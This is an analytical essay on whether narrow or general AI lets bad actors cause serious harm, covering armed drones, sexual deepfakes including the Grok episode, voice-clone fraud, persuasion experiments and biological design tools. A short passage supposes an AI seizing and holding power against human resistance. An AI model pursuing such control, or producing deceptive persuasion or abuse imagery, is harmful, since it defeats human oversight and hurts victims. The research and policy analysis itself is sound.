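AI developers often don't specify who would misuse their models or how many such people there are. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and others don't describe an attacker. One of the more precise descriptions, from the company Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Two companies with different attackers in mind can test the same model and reach different conclusions about its risk without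 noticing that their assumptions about the attacker are the reason.

### Whether AI would weaken the link

The sceptics' argument can be put in terms of a simple product:

people both willing and able = people willing × share of the willing who are able

Suppose, as before, that 8,000 people worldwide are willing to destroy civilisation, and that 180,000, or about one person in 44,000, have the skills for some attack that could do it. If willingness and ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.18, so most likely there would be nobody. The sceptics think the number is even lower, because someone consumed by hatred or delusion is often bad at long, careful work and at keeping colleagues. But if AI made one in a hundred of the willing able to carry out such an attack, 80 people would be both willing and able.

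AI could help more people cause serious harm. It can teach those who lack knowledge, do the work of a team for those whom nobody would join, and shorten projects for those who would otherwise give up. It could also give a secretive group the honest criticism that Aum's insiders had little reason to offer. It is less clear that AI can replace hands-on experience, and it does not supply materials or a laboratory. It also cannot make a person persist after a failure, though it may reduce the time and money lost to each one.

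The same reasoning applies to weak states and other organised groups. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This admission of uncertainty is not evidence that any such programme has had help.

Existing trials mostly test knowledge and skill. In one that Zhang cites, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. This bears on only one of the sceptics' three points, because the trial did not test patience or organisation. Supervised volunteers in a study may also be more persistent than the people who might misuse AI.

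Better evidence would come from real cases. If AI is weakening the link, we should see lone attackers attempting things that used to take a group, and projects taking less time than the American Terrorism Study would lead us to expect. Court records should include people who had failed before, then got further with AI, and plots should start to shift away from guns and bombs. If access to capable AI keeps growing and none of this happens, the view that terrorists simply prefer familiar weapons becomes more convincing. Computer crime is likely to change first because it needs no laboratory, and AI has already done much of the work in some cases of extortion and espionage. A change there would still be weak evidence about biological weapons.

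Waiting for clear cases of misuse is reasonable when the harm builds up over many incidents, because society can survive the early ones and learn from them. When a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the first clear case could be the catastrophe itself. Failed plots and near misses are then much more important as evidence, but police may keep them secret.

### Attempts to put a number on them

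The best-known formal estimates come from Sotos, a physician and US Air Force officer. He multiplies the number of people able to end civilisation by the chance that each of them does so in a given year. This is the λ model from the previous section, with every attempt assumed to succeed. If E is the number able and P the yearly chance for each, the time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

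median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) models how long a civilization lasts when E people are able to destroy it with biotechnology and each has a probability P of doing so in a given year. If P is one in a million, the median lifetime is 231 years with 3,000 able people, 23 years with 30,000, and 3.8 years with 180,000. Sotos thinks narrow software, which he calls "savant" software, will raise E by making biotechnology easier to use, and that this makes it a more urgent danger than a hypothetical superintelligence.

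About 180,000 people published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. This count measures familiarity with a broad field, not the ability to make a weapon. Sotos says the number actually engineering organisms is certainly far smaller, and he calls this part of his argument speculative.

There is no data on P, the chance per year that a person able to end civilisation does so. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but over a 40-year career it means that one researcher in 25,000 would try to end civilisation and succeed. If 180,000 people had been able to do it for the past ten years, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, civilisation would have had only a 17% chance of surviving until now. Perhaps we have been lucky, but more likely the number of people, the yearly chance, or both are too high.

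An average can also hide one person who is far more dangerous than the rest. In another example, Sotos considers the 2,755 people and families who had at least $1 billion, in case money is the real obstacle. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, its median lifetime is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% chance per year instead, it falls to 4.2 years. A similar problem arises if somebody learns the necessary skills in order to use them for destruction. Willingness and ability would then go together, contrary to what sceptics expect, and a survey of ordinary scientists would not reveal it.

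An earlier model by Joseph Cooper, which Sotos describes, uses a lower rate over a larger population. In it, each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population, and humanity lasts 8,000 years on average. Those numbers imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so the population would collapse almost immediately and a small remnant would live through nearly all of the 8,000 years.

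Torres describes types of people but does not count them. *Who would destroy the world?* includes a calculation about accidents, with numbers chosen for illustration: if 500 people each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally setting off a doomsday device, the chance of catastrophe is 99% per decade.

None of these figures should be used as a forecast. They show that a tenfold change in P, which nobody has measured, changes the median lifetime tenfold.

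### The number can change

Willingness to cause harm probably changes over time, but these models also treat it as fixed. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic groups, because hardship and social stress make extreme beliefs more attractive.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom, Ćirković argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes over time, so we should ask what experiences lead people into it. In his view, totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth.

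If he is right, Bostrom's main remedy, much more effective surveillance and policing, could drift towards totalitarianism and create more of the people it is meant to stop. In the λ model, surveillance that stops nine attempts in ten lowers the risk unless it makes people at least ten times as likely to try. If it stops only half, making people twice as likely to try cancels the benefit.

Ćirković has no data on the size of the effect. He relies on the novel and on political theorists' accounts of totalitarian rule, and even in the novel repression is not the only cause, since the astrophysicist's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism. The idea is plausible enough to count as a possible drawback of mass surveillance, but nobody yet knows whether repression would double the number of such people or hardly change it.

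## Which harms a specialised system is enough for

A specialised system is enough for a harm when it can do every step that the attacker can't. It helps to check this one step at a time. Making a fake intimate image is close to a single step, while attacking someone with an armed drone involves obtaining the drone and the explosive, choosing a target, flying to it and hitting it.

Five questions show how far narrow AI can go with a given step:

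1. Is the goal fixed and measurable? Developers train a system by scoring its attempts many times over. "Find the vehicle in this picture" has an answer that a computer can check. "Avoid making the neighbours suspicious" does not.
2. Are training data available? The internet holds a vast number of photographs of faces. Successful coups are few, and no two are much alike.
3. Does the output itself do the harm? A fake picture is complete once the software has made it. A design for a toxic molecule harms nobody until someone makes the substance and delivers it. Some gains also need defending afterwards, such as control of a country.
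4. Who plans the work and repairs failures? Someone has to put the steps in order, notice when one has gone wrong and find another way.
5. Does an opponent adapt? A system trained on last year's examples can fail once the other side changes what it does.

An unfavourable answer doesn't rule out narrow AI. It shows where a person has to step in, and how skilled that person must be.

The test covers planning and repair separately from the individual steps because otherwise almost any harm would pass if the steps were small enough. A bank robbery, for example, can be described as recognising a guard, timing a door and steering a car, each of which is a narrow task. But the more finely we divide the work, the more often somebody has to check one step and hand the result to the next, so the difficulty moves into planning and repair.

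### Generality as a substitute for people

People have to do whatever steps the system can't. A more general system can do more of the steps, so an attacker needs fewer accomplices.

A narrow tool can still need several people to operate it. In Ukraine, both sides use small "first-person-view" drones that a pilot steers by live video. Hitting one target with one drone typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The crew has a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

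An army can assign those people, but a criminal or terrorist has to recruit them, and any of them might go to the police. If each recruit goes to the police with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that a plot with k recruits stays secret is (1 − r)^k. If r is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a plot with five recruits has a 33% chance of staying secret, and a plot with one has an 80% chance. An attacker who needs no recruits avoids this risk.

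Narrow AI can also replace skill, but only in the step it automates. Operators of new Ukrainian AI drones need about 30 minutes of training, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Someone still has to prepare the explosive and decide what to attack. An attacker using narrow AI can therefore find accomplices more easily, because they need less skill, but it takes more general AI to reduce the number of accomplices needed.

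Narrow AI should therefore help organisations more than people acting alone when a harm has many steps. An army already has planners, engineers and mechanics, so it can use a system that improves only one part of the job. A person acting alone gets little from the same system unless the other steps are easy. The court cases over sexual images fit this pattern, since those offenders worked alone on a harm with hardly any other steps.

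Linking narrow systems can also replace some people. Ukraine's Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and it now combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. CSIS expects software of this kind eventually to make decisions from detecting a target through to choosing the weapon. It would then do much of the coordination that people do now, although each component might still be narrow.

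In early 2026, general-purpose AI could not yet fully replace a team. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which planning and repair require. They also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. At that pace, the finding about errors may already be out of date.

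### Six harms compared

| Harm | Fixed, measurable goal? | Training data? | Does the output do the harm? | Who plans and repairs? | Does an opponent adapt? | Is narrow AI enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image fakes | Yes, a convincing likeness | Plentiful | Yes | The user, by trying again | Hardly | Yes |
| Voice-clone fraud | Yes for the voice, less so for the conversation | Plentiful | No, the victim has to believe it and pay | The fraudster | Yes, banks and wary victims | Yes, if a person runs the fraud |
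| Armed drones with target recognition | Yes, find and hit a type of object | Yes, for those with suitable footage | No, it needs a drone, an explosive and a way to reach the target | A crew | Yes, with jamming, decoys and camouflage | Yes for recognition and final guidance |
| Design of toxic molecules or proteins | Partly, since a predicted effect may not be a real one | Partly | No, someone has to make and deliver the substance | People with laboratory skills | Yes, through medical and public health measures | For the design only |
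| Multi-stage computer intrusion | For single stages | Good for common software, poor for a particular network | Often, because commands can do damage directly | Skilled people or a more general AI agent | Yes, sometimes during the attack | For single stages only |
| An AI holding power against human resistance | No | No, it has never happened | No, the AI has to defend its position | The AI itself | Yes, constantly | No |

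Narrow AI alone is not enough to cause harm with a molecule or a computer intrusion. The remaining work for a molecule is physical, while most of the remaining work for an intrusion is planning and problem-solving on a computer, which a more general AI system can take over.

An AI holding power against human resistance is the one harm in the table that narrow AI could not cause on its own. The people who would normally repair the system's failures would now be its opponents. If it controlled the power grid, they could cut the cables, and if it read their messages, they could meet in person. To stay in control, it would have to handle tactics that nobody had trained it on, in any field its opponents chose, which requires generality more or less by definition.

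A government could use narrow tools such as face recognition to stay in power, but officials and police would do the planning, so this would be misuse by people. Evidence that narrow AI can do serious harm is no reason to stop worrying that a very capable general system might take control for itself.

### What the software does in an armed drone

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone with no explosive by hand and chose a target on his video monitor, and a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone steered itself towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. In combat, the software takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight.

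Recognising and following a vehicle suits narrow AI well, because the goal is clear and the war supplies the data. The maker, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, used hours of combat footage to teach its software to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the firm, told NPR that the software is very different from the AI behind Claude, a general-purpose model, and called his drones "sort of calculators". He has a commercial reason to make them sound less threatening, but the military analyst Oleksii Hetman gives a similar account in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. He says the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

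The main benefit of guidance software is that a drone can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. Most drones depend on a constant radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can break. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that a Ukrainian drone struck a Russian tank in November 2025 after its link had failed. A human had selected the target, and the software then guided the final phase.

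Automated navigation appears to raise drones' success rates considerably. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) estimates an increase from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It describes this as three to four times as likely to succeed, but the midpoints of the two ranges imply a fivefold rise. An army would need about seven drones for each success at 15%, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. These are round figures from a war, not results of a controlled trial, and success can include landing within a reasonable distance of the target.

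A recognition model costs almost nothing to copy, but each copy used in an attack needs its own drone and explosive charge, and someone has to bring the drone within range. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month because it has factories, supply lines and trained units. A small group with the same software could attack only as often as its supply of drones and explosives allowed.

People also have to keep the software working. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, and CSIS reports that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate. According to the same study, the models recognise targets in combat at an average range of about 1 km, up from 300 metres. An army can maintain that range because its drones keep sending back new pictures. A terrorist group would find it much harder to retrain a model, but might not need to if it attacked civilians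 without decoys or jammers.

The number of these drones in use is unclear. Breaking Defense (2025) put AI-guided drones at about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases and reported an analyst's estimate that the military wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. In September 2026 McAuliffe found no reliable totals, but reports suggested that semi-autonomous drones were still a small percentage of the millions that both sides had deployed. Ukraine is not a bad actor, since it uses the drones to defend itself against an invasion, but its experience is evidence of what the technology can do.

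### Libya and the dispute over autonomous killing

Guiding a drone to a target that a person has chosen is different from choosing the target. A US Defense Department directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some weapons that meet this definition are decades old. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle over an area, search for air-defence radars and dive onto them. It needed no machine learning, because it could find the radars by the signals they emit.

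The best-known claim that an AI weapon chose human targets concerns Libya, where forces of the UN-recognised government began an offensive against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said these weapons had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability", meaning they could attack without a data link to an operator.

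The report does not quite say that robots hunted people on their own, though news outlets took it to mean that this might have happened for the first time. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints an analysis by the journalist James Vincent, who pointed out that the panel never states outright that an autonomous weapon killed anyone, and leaves unclear whether the attacks took place without a link to an operator. Vincent also quoted the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but in the panel's report that phrase describes losses among their air-defence missile systems.

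Vincent interviewed two specialists, who read the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that it could be used that way but said we don't know that it was. Kallenborn also explained that the question is hard to settle because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target.

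The Turkish side denied the claim. Özgür Güleryüz, head of the manufacturer STM, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir said that Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. His answer does not cover what Libyan forces did with the same weapon. STM had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets including people. In 2026 STM announced that a swarm of 20 Kargu drones had destroyed targets fully autonomously in a military exercise. That claim came after six more years of development, so it is weak evidence of what the drones did in Libya in 2020.

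Even if the Kargu-2's software did choose its own targets, the drone was used alongside extensive military support. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya describes Turkish frigates and missile systems that kept Haftar's aircraft away, military advisers who reorganised the planning, self-propelled guns, rocket launchers, larger armed drones and equipment that jammed Haftar's own drones. The panel considered Turkey's technology as a whole decisive, but its account doesn't show how much the Kargu-2 contributed.

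### Later claims from Ukraine

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made a more explicit claim in June 2026, reporting that Ukraine had tested drones two years earlier that would attack anything in a given area. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company that took no part in the test. The drones flew to a section of the front and then switched to a "Terminator mode" that searched for targets. There was apparently no video of the attack, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human pilots sent other drones to look afterwards, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

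That is weak evidence, because soldiers die at the front for many reasons. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, as Tom's Hardware notes, but officials have discussed loosening the rule with defence companies.

The evidence on Russia's V2U drone is better because Ukrainian analysts have examined recovered ones. McAuliffe reports that they found a computer running AI decision-making software, and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so nobody could have steered those in flight. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy. These statements can both be true if the second uses a stricter standard. The V2U can select and attack a target after launch,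 but CSIS's stricter standard requires a drone to work out the route, target and method itself when given only a goal.

AI can contribute to a deadly attack even when it makes only a small part of the targeting decision. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that in a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, a drone had instructions to fly towards a petrol station, where an AI system chose the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks that it recognised. The strike killed three civilians, who were already in danger because people had decided to send the drone there.

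Soldiers who obey the laws of war have to tell combatants from civilians, and Kallenborn warned that current software might mistake a child for a soldier. An attacker who is willing to hit anyone doesn't have to make that distinction, so target recognition is easier for them than for a lawful army. Errors that would make a weapon unacceptable to that army might not deter a terrorist.

### Armed groups outside the state

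There is much less evidence that non-state groups use target recognition than that they use drones. The Houthis in Yemen answered US attacks with cheap Iranian-made drones (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025), but a drone can reach a fixed target without target recognition. Libya is closer to an example of non-state use, because the government side's forces included thousands of Syrian fighters and armed groups had worked their way into state institutions. But a state supplied the weapons and much of the expertise.

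Software is probably not the main obstacle for such groups. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine improved its drones by retraining publicly available AI models on combat data. A group without state backing would lack the combat footage and the engineers to use it, but it might accept a less accurate system. Software that works without a radio link would also weaken defences that rely on jamming. The group would still need people to prepare and launch the drones, and an explosive charge for each one. These give the police something to look for, which a ban on the software would not.

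## Fake images, cloned voices and automated persuasion

Unlike the software in an armed drone, a fake sexual picture does much of its harm as soon as it exists, and sharing it does more. The evidence that narrow AI can be enough to cause serious harm is therefore strongest here.

An image-editing model changes a picture according to a written instruction. A video model can turn one photograph into a clip a few seconds long. A voice-cloning model takes a recording of a person and some text, and produces audio that sounds like that person reading the text aloud. None of these models needs to plan, because the user can try again if the result is unconvincing.

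Making a convincing fake with today's tools takes some judgment but very little skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contrasts these tools with older face-swapping software, which required so much expertise that few people could make convincing fakes.

### Abuse imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). They found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, as The Star reported in *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported this as a 26,362% rise, a percentage that is so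 large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category under UK law.

Together, the two growth rates suggest that still images became less common. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills, compared with only about 4,600 stills in 2025. If the IWF used the same criteria for both counts, all of the growth came from video. Offenders may have switched to video as it improved, or the analysts, who can count only what they find, may have come across different sites.

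AI material is still a small part of the whole. The IWF confirmed 63,682 videos of all kinds as criminal in 2025, according to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, and the AI videos equal about 5% of that number. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, an IWF analyst says colleagues used to mention an overly polished look as a sign of AI, but that this sign had become less reliable by 2025. Some AI videos may therefore have passed as real, so the true share may be higher.

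In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who tried to generate abuse imagery, according to figures cited in *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). These reports don't show how many images were made, because an attempt may fail and one user may make many attempts.

### Nudify services and the people behind them

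Medeiros and colleagues also looked at the trade in "nudify" tools. Over 165 days in 2025, they found links in six Reddit forums to 54 commercial nudify apps, and they cite an earlier investigation that found over 100 in the Apple and Google app stores. Neither number measures how many people are in the business, because one operator can run several apps. The operators sell credits, which customers spend on pictures, and promoters advertise the apps in forums.

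Other people make fakes for strangers without charging. Cui and colleagues collected posts from one anonymous message board for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people. Of these, 21% came from the 61 people who posted under a name and shared at least five each. The most prolific posted 780, or 19 a day. Some appeared to want recognition from other users, and some used the free pictures to advertise paid commissions. The researchers couldn't measure how much of the rest also came from a few people, because those posters were anonymous.

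Users of the board made 16,876 requests for fake pictures, but only 23% received one. Three-quarters of the requests were for pictures of people who weren't famous.

Non-celebrities appeared in 56% of the fakes, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the abuse has moved from public figures to people the users know. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the change because the main site in earlier studies allowed only celebrities. The software that separated celebrities from non-celebrities also misclassified 12 of 100 test images.

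### The Grok episode

The people whose requests went unanswered on that board lacked the skill or equipment to make a fake themselves. For a few weeks around New Year 2026, they could get one by replying to a photograph on the social network X and asking its chatbot, Grok, for it.

Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

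The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher figure, three million, including about 23,000 images of children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in underwear or swimwear, so some of these pictures may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) is therefore too definite in stating that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

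Even the lower estimate of 1.8 million pictures is very high by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At 200,000 pictures a day, Grok's users passed that number in about five hours, though many of their pictures were much less explicit than the forum's videos.

Grok is a general-purpose system, but these users needed only the ability that a nudify app sells. Grok added a huge audience and removed the need to search for a tool. In the λ model, this raised N, the number of people able to do the harm. It probably raised p as well, because people who would never have looked for a nudify app could see others making these requests in public and copy them. Nobody has published a count of the users, so we don't know whether millions of people made one picture each or a much smaller group made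 most of them.

The episode was also easier to stop because X could act alone, which no single company could do against 54 nudify apps. On 8 January X restricted image requests to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X later blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing, although Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X itself extends well beyond Grok.

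Officials took longer to act. The UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation in January, as Computer Weekly reported in *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in December.

### Cloned voices and fraud

A cloned voice does less of the work than a fake picture does, because a person still has to run the fraud.

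The best public figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025. About 2% of complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million).

Voice cloning accounts for little of that money. In "distress" scams, a caller imitates a relative who supposedly needs urgent help. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Some frauds against businesses also use cloned voices, with the caller posing as an executive and asking for a transfer, but all AI-related losses from that kind of fraud came to $30 million. Fake investments made up 71% of the AI-related total. Fraudsters promote them by using AI to write to thousands of people at once and to produce videos of celebrities recommending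 the investment.

These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI points out that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but a person who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product might mention AI even if the fraudster never used it. The FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years, so its data can't yet show how fast the problem is growing.

In 2025 the FBI received over 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, but that number includes cases with and without AI. Only 1,764 of the 89,129 complaints about extortion of any kind mentioned AI. Financial losses are also a poor measure of the harm. Victims under 20 reported losing about $115 each on average, but that figure leaves out the shame and fear that, according to the FBI, often stop victims from asking for help.

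### Can a small model persuade people?

Even a fairly small model seems to be good enough to write a single persuasive message, although persuasion in general looks like a harder task for narrow AI because people differ and can argue back. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised survey experiment with 25,982 people that tested 720 messages on ten US political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes.

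Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so making a model bigger adds little persuasiveness once it can do both. A propagandist who only wants to post messages can therefore use a model small enough to run at home.

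Persuading someone in conversation is harder, because the other person can raise any objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, without knowing which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

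The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

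The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still finished about four points behind it.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This favours a dishonest persuader, who can skip checking what the AI writes.

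In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

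All the AI persuaders were leading general-purpose models, so the experiments don't show that a narrow or small model could persuade people in conversation. The finding about speed makes this plausible, since a small model can also produce many claims quickly, but someone would have to test it.

### Persuasion outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. There is no good evidence yet that these conversations have changed an election or a policy.

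One reason for doubt is that the participants were paid, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger that much attention. If one voter in a hundred did, and each moved by 13 points, the average opinion of all voters would shift by 0.13 points, and most of that shift would disappear within months. A change that small could still decide a very close vote, but tracing the result to the AI would be almost impossible. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not measure this.

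A fraudster can profit from a success rate too low to be useful to a political campaign. The average investment complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $145,000, so one victim in a thousand conversations is enough. Investment fraud is therefore where persuasive AI-written text is most likely to have already done serious damage. However, the FBI's figures don't show how many of the victims would also have been deceived by a human writer. Investment complaints that did not mention AI involved another $8 billion in losses.

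### Who bears the harm

Some groups are harmed much more than others. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints to the FBI but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Women are the main targets of sexual fakes. AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women. Children are at risk from classmates as well as strangers. Medeiros and colleagues cite incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them in a single case.

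These harms add up victim by victim, so each prolific offender who stops reduces the harm. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, the ten most active named posters supplied about 13.5% of the fakes. If they had stopped, the total would have fallen by that much unless others had replaced them. Replacements would not have been hard to find, since 17 of the 61 regular posters were already sharing technical advice with other users.

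## Specialised models in chemistry and biology

Chemical and biological weapons are the hardest case for the claim that narrow AI is enough for serious harm. They could do far more damage than fake images or fraud, and specialised models are already very good at the design stage, but most of the remaining work is physical.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because few responsible scientists would attempt such an experiment. Bengio and colleagues point out that even studying how AI helps with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore mostly use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and must then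 judge how far the results apply to the dangerous ones.

### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or generates proteins, genes or genomes. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes these AI tools as narrow but highly capable. Scientists can write a protein or a stretch of DNA as a string of letters. A model trained on millions of these strings can propose new ones, much as a language model proposes new sentences.

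Some proteins designed by AI work very well. Chan and colleagues describe a model, ProGen, that generated working enzymes, some sharing as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attach to a chosen target between 3 and 300 times as strongly as those made with earlier methods.

| | Biological design tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biological sequences, structures and measurements | Mostly text and images |
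| What the user provides | A sequence, a structure or a property to aim for | A question in ordinary language |
| What comes back | A new sequence, a structure or a score | An explanation, a plan or help with a problem |
| Who can use it | Mostly people with training in biology and computing | Almost anyone |
| Can it refuse? | Generally not | Yes, though users sometimes get round this |

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request because the user has to describe it in words, which often reveal its purpose. A model that takes only sequences as input gets no information about why someone wants a protein. Chan and colleagues therefore think most of the protection has to come from outside the model, for example by controlling who can use it.

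Design tools have been hard for beginners to use. Users often have to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, write small programs, interpret technical results and combine several tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading AI models. A beginner who downloads a tool may not be able to tell a good result from a useless one.

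The NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that tools made for one purpose still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. It also finds that the large models struggle with cases very different from their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. A new pathogen could well be very different from that data.

### From a design to a release

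An attacker would have to choose or design an agent, obtain materials, make the agent, test it, produce enough of it and release it. A design tool helps mainly with the first step. It can also reduce testing by predicting which candidates are worth making, but it can't do the testing.

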